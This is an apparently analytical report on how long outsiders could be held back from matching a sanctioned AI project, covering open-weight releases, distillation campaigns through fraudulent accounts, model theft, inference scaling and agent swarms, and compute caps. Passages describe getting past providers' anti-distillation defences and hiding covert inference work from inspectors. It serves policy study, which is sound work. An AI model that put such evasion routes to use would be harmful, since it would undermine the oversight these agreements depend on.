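Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, in a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. These lags were shorter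 than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

All these lags are between models that companies have released. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so a sanctioned project that took over those models would start with a lead larger than these lags.

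The lag also depends on whether capable developers choose to publish their models. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score and found that Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, which was seven months older. Epoch AI notes that since then Alibaba has kept its best models closed and Meta has wavered on publishing, while Baidu began to publish its models after DeepSeek's success.

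### Why released models set a floor

A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot monitor the model's users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines. A later agreement could forbid new releases, but inspectors could never be sure that they had found every copy of the models already released. Outsiders could keep using the best model published before the ban for as long as they had chips to run it.

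This floor rises with each release. If open-weight models lag by six or seven months, one with the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have been due in October or November. AISI warns that past lags do not show whether open models can match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. But Epoch AI has already used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

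If the danger threshold lies well above the floor, starting from a released model saves outsiders little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An outsider who continued training it would save at most roughly that amount, which is less than 1 per cent of the compute needed if the requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP. Open-weight models are more useful to outsiders for assisting research and helping to train other models.

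### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the *teacher*, and records its answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then trains a weaker model, the *student*, to predict those answers one token at a time. For each answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

**loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)**

Here p₁ is the probability the student assigns to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answer.

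In the original form of the method, the student learns the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the answer alone. Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all these probabilities, but anyone with a copy of the teacher can calculate them.

DeepSeek tested how much ability this transfers by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

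| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training step itself took little compute. One pass through 4 billion tokens takes the largest student about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a day and a half. But Alibaba had already pretrained that student. Judging by the compute for Qwen2.5-72B, the pretraining took around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as R1 itself. Distillation improved the student's reasoning but did not replace its pretraining. An outsider could skip the pretraining too, because Alibaba had published the student.

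Distillation appears to save the most compute on narrow tests. Epoch AI found that distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. It expects a several-fold saving over a broad range of abilities. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training text, although distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the benefits as very uneven, and greatest where a developer has not yet built its own training process for a skill.

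The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. Anthropic trained student models on the work of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a score of 80.4 per cent for a student that saw the full reasoning and 71.8 per cent for one that saw only summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore weakens distillation but does not prevent it.

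Removing dangerous subjects from the answers may not be enough either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and attributes this to the student's better general reasoning.

Student models do not learn everything this way. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. Outsiders would still have to build the practice tasks and pay for that training.

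### The scale of copying in 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns Anthropic reported in September were much larger. Two figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's report.

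| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

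Even if an exchange averaged only 1,000 tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its Qwen student models.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. China's commerce ministry rejected the claims as "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports.

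The evidence that copying took place is stronger than the evidence of how much it mattered. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and neither it nor the agencies measured how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude. The agencies also say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later versions. Interconnects says much distillation is fairly mundane, such as having a model clean up existing training data.

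Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data distillers obtain by about 90 to 99 per cent. For a campaign of 150 billion tokens, a 90 per cent cut would leave 15 billion, still more than DeepSeek needed for its student models, and a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 billion. The defences also cost Anthropic revenue, since distillers are paying customers, and according to 许, Anthropic warns that they can move to a competitor's less protected model. If a monopoly allowed several companies to sell access, the company with the weakest defences would largely determine how much outsiders could copy.

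### A student needs a teacher

Distillers react quickly to new models. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Each public release by a sanctioned project would therefore give outsiders a better model to distill almost at once.

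A project that released nothing would prevent distillation, because outsiders need access to a model to collect its answers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public, though it might have missed some.

Even if the project kept its models secret, outsiders could still train their own models on answers they had already saved and on the outputs of open-weight models. But they would not get far beyond the best models released before the monopoly began using these sources alone.

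### Theft of models

The best-known leak of a model's parameters began with an authorised copy. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA models, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. A sanctioned project would face the same risk if it let several governments hold copies of its models, and those models would be much more dangerous.

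State-backed hackers also steal unpublished software. Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used Claude in its operations and stole the complete development kit for a military drone's vision system. Within several days, the group had worked out the product's design, components and suppliers.

A stolen model above the danger threshold would end the race-free period, as any other copy would. Stealing a weaker model would raise the floor to the project's level on the day of the theft. Outsiders could also train their own models on the stolen model's outputs, with full access to its probabilities and reasoning.

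The risk of theft also accumulates over time. If a project had a 5 per cent chance each year of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 40 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real probability, but it must be very low for a long period to pass without a race.

### Which methods travel easily?

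Outsiders can learn some methods from published papers. DeepSeek, for example, published the main design ideas behind V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI. These ideas should also improve the largest models, so a sanctioned project would benefit too.

A capable team may not need the paper to build a similar model. After Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small group of academics built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. They knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard measure, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train.

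Outsiders can sometimes benefit just from knowing that an approach works. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic needed about two weeks. A sanctioned project that announced a breakthrough could show outsiders where to look even if it revealed no details.

Other advances are harder to pass on. *AI 2040* gives three examples: large libraries of reinforcement-learning tasks, engineering that fits software closely to particular chips, and methods that need a lot of compute. A paper can describe a library of a million practice tasks, but a reader would still have to build the tasks and check that the scoring works. Software tuned for Nvidia's newest chips may be of little use on older chips or on Huawei's. Because Plan A makes research public, *AI 2040* calls for rules that steer companies towards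 advances that are hard to copy.

These barriers are weaker against a dishonest employee. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, engineering details that papers leave out. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Outsiders can also steal ideas without an insider's help. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read discussions of OpenAI's technology on an internal staff forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

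AI may also help outsiders rebuild what they cannot copy. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments and work on model designs. If open-weight models become good enough at such work, a sanctioned project's task libraries will give it less protection against outsiders.

### Does the catch-up rate already include copying?

Most measured catch-up rates already include some copying. Epoch AI's index puts Kimi K2.5 at 148 points and GPT-5 at 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and took about an eleventh of the compute, although GPT-5's compute figure is speculative. This would count as very fast catch-up, but part of the compute saving may have come from copying GPT-5. The three American agencies list GPT-5 among the models Moonshot distilled, though they don't say which version of Kimi benefited.

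The agencies similarly object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Writing that data takes relatively little compute. A teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, or 0.5 per cent of the compute for R1. The larger omission is the cost of training the teacher, which somebody else had already paid.

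A measured rate of 10 or 20 already includes the advantage outsiders get from distilling, so shortening the race-free period again because they can distil would count that advantage twice. For a sealed project, the measured rate is too high because it includes help that outsiders would no longer get.

The size of the correction depends on when the copying began. Distillation raises the measured rate at which compute requirements fall only if it saved followers a larger fraction of their compute at the end of the period than at the beginning. A constant fraction would lower the requirement throughout the period without making it fall faster. The savings plausibly grew over the period of Scher's data, 2023 to 2025, since the agencies date the Chinese campaigns from late 2024.

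The table is based on the assumption that the whole saving from distillation appeared during the two and a half years those data cover. A fourfold saving then accounts for a factor of 1.7 a year, and a tenfold saving for a factor of 2.5.

| Measured catch-up rate | Saving from distillation | Rate without it | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4-fold | 5.7 | 2.6 |
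| 10 | 10-fold | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 16 | None | 16 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 4-fold | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 10-fold | 6.4 | 2.5 |

The fourfold case fits Epoch AI's view that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It may still overstate the correction, because some followers were already distilling before 2023. Subtracting the full gain from reasoning models as well would count some of the same gain twice, because followers acquired some of their reasoning ability by distillation.

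Ho, Denain and colleagues found earlier that leaving out known distilled models hardly changes the rate at which compute requirements fall. The 2026 accusations also weaken that finding, because they concern undisclosed copying, and leaving out known distilled models would not remove models that were distilled secretly.

Correcting the rate for distillation doesn't remove the effect of other help that followers received, such as published methods and the knowledge that a goal was attainable. If a project also kept its research secret, outsiders would progress at a rate closer to 1.5 to 5, which seems reasonable for those who have a few thousand chips and make their own discoveries. That range already assumes they cannot copy, so it needs no further correction. The recent rate of 10 to 20 applies to outsiders who can still query the best models and read about the methods behind them. Under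 Plan A, companies would sell access and publish their research, so a covert project could query their models and learn their methods.

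## Can existing models become dangerous without more training?

A model's parameters stay the same once training ends, but people can keep finding ways to get more out of it. They can let it reason for longer, run it many times and keep the best answer, connect it to other software, or have many copies work together. Outsiders could do all of this with the open-weight models they already have, and a ban on large training runs would not stop them.

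Using a model better or more heavily effectively lowers C in the formula for T, because a model trained with less compute may then cross the danger threshold.

### Ways to get more from a finished model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can let it write more of them. The user can also ask for a hundred answers and choose the most common one, one that passes a test, or the one a second model rates highest. Tools such as a web browser or a programming environment let the model look things up and run code. *Scaffolding* is the software that coordinates these methods. It splits a task into steps, keeps notes, passes results between copies of the model, and prompts the model to try again after a failure. A model that works through a task on its own in this way is an *agent*.

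Agents can do some things that a model on its own cannot. In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 web search, equipment manuals and control of a laboratory robot. When they asked for ibuprofen, the agent could look up a procedure, write the robot's code and correct its own errors.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods improve different abilities, so their benefits are hard to compare. The first systematic attempt came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

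**CEG = C′/C**

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute a similar model would need to match the first model's improved score without the new method. If adding a search engine helps as much as training with five times the compute, the CEG is 5.

Most of the methods reviewed had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Some required extra training, typically using less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The table gives five examples.

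| Method | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Having a trained checker choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
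| An agent that tests and revises its own programs | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs | Over 100 on a programming test | None | 1,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. They took the scores from other papers, whose authors had reason to choose tests that made their methods look good. A method can also have a high CEG just because extra training hardly helps on the test used. Step-by-step reasoning gave smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models. Most of the methods help only with certain tasks, whereas extra training tends to help with nearly everything. Combining several methods probably doesn't multiply their gains.

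Later evidence supports gains of roughly this size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the CEG of the first reasoning models at about 10 on three tests of science and mathematics. Only about half of the benefit came from reasoning for longer, and the rest from the reinforcement learning that taught the models to reason. Longer reasoning alone was therefore worth a factor of about three, which is half of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale.

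Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for exchanging inference for training. Earlier studies suggest that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. Ord uses a value near the middle:

**effective training compute = actual training compute × R⁰·⁷**

R is the factor by which the user increases inference. Ten times the inference has about the same effect as 5 times the training, and a hundred times the inference has about the same effect as 25 times the training. The four methods in the table that need more compute per use fit this rule fairly well, with exponents between 0.5 and 0.95.

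*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a more generous exchange rate between training and inference compute, at which doubling one makes up for halving the other. Even then, each improvement takes a larger increase in inference compute than the last, as it does with training compute.

By Ord's rule, an outsider who ran Kimi K2.5 with 100 times its usual inference compute could get results like those of a similar model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Kimi K2.5. That saving in training compute would shorten the race-free period by 1.4 years at a catch-up rate of 10, or 2.9 years at a rate of 3.

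A planner should subtract those years only if C describes a model in ordinary use. Evaluators often already use a great deal of inference when they test dangerous abilities. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at AISI in which Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens on one simulated network attack. A value of C taken from that test would include most of the benefit of heavy use.

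Better methods might also keep making an old model more capable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining are worth a threefold increase in efficiency each year. At that rate, a model released today would perform in three years as if it had been trained with 27 times as much compute. That is probably too high for a model that gets no further training, because the estimate includes methods that require new training, and nearly all the methods studied date from 2022 and 2023. The higher catch-up rates already include such improvements, so multiplying them by another factor of three would count the improvements twice.

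### The same model with better scaffolding

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the training programme MATS, shows how much a model's scaffold, the software around it, can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold, which provided two command-line tools and a file editor and allowed up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2 per cent.

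The better scaffolds typically used more inference, and their designers often wrote special prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and trying again. The comparison therefore reflects several advantages at once, some of which might not help outside this benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026, using 17 models with the simple scaffold and the best published results. The forecasts did not allow for the growth in inference that began with OpenAI's o1.

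| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best scaffolds, January 2026 | When the best models reach 90%, simple scaffold | When they reach 90%, best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

In software engineering, good scaffolding was worth nearly two years of progress in models. In cybersecurity it was worth only six months, probably because far fewer people tried to build good scaffolds for Cybench. Anyone who tested a model with a simple scaffold and judged it safe could have been wrong about what the same model would do a few months later with a better scaffold.

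These dates are uncertain because the trends are based on few frontier models. The 95 per cent interval for when models with the best scaffolds would reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified ran from October 2025 to September 2027. Developers have trained newer models to plan, use tools and check their own work, so scaffolding may add less to them than it did to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

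In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem through very heavy use of one model. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for about 90 years. It asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. The agents could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

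Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The work on Navier–Stokes produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

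The number of agents probably contributed a good deal, but nobody can say how much, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a smaller group or a weaker model. The larger group also had the earlier solution to build on, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. The rumour turned out to be about two mathematicians' work on the related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor the agents saw that work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

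The result also depended on an unreleased OpenAI frontier model, which the company describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would have to use an open-weight model, and there is no evidence that 10,000 copies of one could have found the proof.

### Attacks with models that anyone can get

Criminals and state-backed hackers are already using available models in this way. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Security specialists originally designed this software to test their own defences. Attackers reportedly used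 one such program, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run in large numbers. But the NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that basic security measures would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents are also "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier.

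This is the clearest evidence that better software can make existing models more harmful without a new training run. It does not show that these models are now capable of catastrophic harm. Using a password that an organisation left exposed takes less skill than breaking into a well-defended power grid. Still, low-skill attacks could do great damage in total if enough organisations neglect basic precautions.

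Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they organised the models' work, rather than in their technical skill.

### Where heavier use stops helping

McFadyen and colleagues tested how far larger token budgets raise scores by running six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under two conditions. After each answer, the model received either feedback on whether the answer was correct or only an acknowledgement, depending on the condition. The table shows the improvement, averaged over the two conditions, when the budget rose from the usual upper limit to a much larger one.

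| Benchmark | Token budget per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

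The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence of a limit, because the budgets were already large and less than doubled. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence, since a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

AISI's cybersecurity tests showed few signs of a limit to the gains from using more tokens. All ten models tested on 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. In the longer simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The two oldest models tested on FrontierMath also levelled off earlier than most newer ones. Using more compute to run a model can therefore make up for some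 missing training, but a weak model may never solve a task that a stronger one can.

Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference can't overcome. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau, but developers had to do a lot of research before a model could use that much.

Extra attempts help most when someone can tell which answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, they raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it was not. Even the smaller gain overstates the benefit to a user without an answer key, who would have to choose one answer, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the answers was correct.

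Mathematics and hacking suit large teams of agents because a computer can check a proof in Lean and a hacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. Someone making a biological weapon would get much slower feedback, because many mistakes show up only in a laboratory. AI research lies in between, since a program can quickly score a small experiment but not a method whose benefits appear only at scale.

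### How many agents could outsiders run?

Every agent needs a share of a chip's capacity, so the number of chips outside the monopoly's control limits how many agents can run on them. OpenAI's figures help estimate that share. Writing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours requires an average of about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 per agent for 10,000 agents.

If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, so this estimate assumes that an H100 reaches 10 per cent of its rated speed. At that rate, it could generate about 500 tokens a second, enough for 12 agents.

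Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. If training took 100,000 chips, one million copies would be 10 per chip, which is close to 12.

The reported cost suggests far fewer agents per chip. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". The TasteVal researchers paid $2.50 for an hour on an H100. At that price, $2 million would pay for about 9,000 H100s for 88 hours, or roughly one per agent, and $9 million would pay for four per agent. The calculation counts only output tokens, but agents also have to read long documents and each other's messages, and OpenAI's model may be much larger than the calculation assumes. However, the reported cost may include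 more than chips, which would mean fewer chips per agent.

The table uses both estimates.

| Chips (H100e) | Agents, if each needs four chips | Agents, if each needs one chip | Agents, if 12 share a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters | 4 | 16 | 190 |
| 2,000, one hidden cluster | 500 | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| 1.6 million, 3% of the world total hidden | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 19 million |
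| 3.7 million, China at the end of 2026 | 900,000 | 3.7 million | 44 million |

A group with 2,000 chips would need between about 37 hours and 73 days to generate as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes effort, depending on the assumptions. A group with 16 chips would need between six months and 25 years. The six-month figure is optimistic, because 16 H100s have only about 1.3 terabytes of memory, and one of the leading open-weight models would fill most of it.

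MIRI's limit on cluster size would therefore prevent small groups from running large teams of agents, but a covert programme with a few thousand chips could still run a large team. Running the agents would leave fewer chips for training, and the longer each agent reasoned, the fewer agents the programme could run. Ord points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

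### Why limits on training compute miss this route

A cap on training compute applies when someone trains a model, but the improvements in scaffolding and inference come afterwards. OpenAI's agents would not have counted towards such a cap, because none of the computing they used was training. Based on the cost estimate, they used between 1 and 6 per cent of the chip time needed for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

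Many of the methods that do require some training use too little compute for inspectors to notice. One thousandth of the compute for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft would begin monitoring. One hundredth would be monitored but still within the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if someone increased its inference compute 10,000-fold. On many tasks, though, its performance would probably plateau before then.

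Regulators could set a lower cap for models trained to make good use of extra inference. Ord thinks this is possible but would make the rules more complicated and harder to apply. Any training cap sorts models into safe and dangerous ones, but the danger also depends on how people use them.

Limits on chips work better because they apply whatever the chips are doing, but a government could still misuse the large data centres that an agreement permits. From outside, a data centre running thousands of agents on a secret project can look much like one serving a million ordinary customers. An inspector who has confirmed only that the data centre is not training a model has not ruled out such a project. Inference is also easier than training to spread over several sites, so a government could divide the work among data centres that each appear to be serving ordinary customers.

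## How many years do the estimates give?

Published estimates of how long governments could hold outsiders back range from about one year to several decades, and one critic's figure is almost 2,000 years. The estimates assume very different numbers of hidden chips, rates of progress and danger thresholds. Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement give the most detailed estimates.

### Plan A's secret project

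Plan A estimates that if China began preparing a year before a deal with the United States, a competent effort could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the chips later. Where its scenario includes a secret project, Plan A assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

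AI Futures Project's schedule has a deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040. It works only if no secret project can build superintelligence in less than eleven years.

The planners expect such a project to be slow mainly because it would have so little compute. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research, 200 times the secret project's whole stock. The project could copy published methods but not data centres, so the deal encourages companies to make progress through larger training runs. The planners also expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring will make them very confident that no secret project exists.

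Calculations with the planners' model of AI progress show how much a shortage of compute slows a developer. Suppose a developer loses nine tenths of its compute. It can run fewer experiments, so it improves its methods r times more slowly at first. Its training runs are also smaller, so it needs better methods than before to reach the same capability. The exponent β again describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. The developer then takes N times as long to get from one level of capability to another:

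**N¹⁺ᵝ = r × 10ᵝ**

The planners put r at about 2.5, based on interviews and surveys. If β is 1, then N² = 25 and the developer takes five times as long. Simulations of the full model give a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses a figure of five from the planners for each tenfold difference in compute.

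If that rule also holds for larger differences, a step that took a company with 20 million H100e one year would take a project with 500,000 H100e 13 years, or between 7 and 28 years using the interval from the simulations. This calculation could explain the planners' estimate of more than a decade, but it assumes that the project has to make its own discoveries.

One of AI Futures Project's planners gave another example, set in a world that has dismantled its chip industry. A secret project with 100,000 chips makes its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040, and by 2040 it is a few years from fully automating AI research. Its compute requirements would fall by a factor of only 1.26 to 1.58 a year, around or below the low end of the 1.5 to 5 estimated earlier for outsiders who make their own discoveries.

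The planner thought this project would be more dangerous in that world than under Plan A, where everyone else would also have powerful AI and 100,000 chips would give little strategic advantage. The decade in Plan A is therefore partly an estimate of how long a secret project would need to overpower its rivals. Such a project could reach a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, much sooner.

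### What critics of Plan A dispute

In the online discussion of the scenario, one critic argued that researchers who can still share their ideas will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

The human brain suggests that such an algorithm is possible. A different critic pointed out that 1.5 million H100e could perform as many operations as well over a million brains, if a brain performs 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, which happens to equal MIRI's cap on training. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and much of the brain's ability comes from evolution, which the thirty-year count leaves out. Nobody knows how to train an AI that efficiently, but the comparison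 makes it hard to rule out that someone could.

Critics also doubt that governments can slow the improvement of methods. One argued that regulators would struggle to recognise a dangerous improvement, that companies would copy it before anyone acted, and that regulation could at most halve the pace of progress. According to another commenter, Romeo Dean, one of the planners, conceded in an interview that making research public would not slow progress enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

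Some participants preferred to restrict the supply of chips instead. One estimated that heavy restrictions would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if research continued. Another thought that rebuilding a dismantled chip industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. Both estimates are experienced commenters' judgements, with no published calculation behind them.

### MIRI's 16-chip limit

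MIRI's draft depends on outsiders having far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored cluster partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The limit would also affect few hobbyists, because individuals rarely own 16 H100s.

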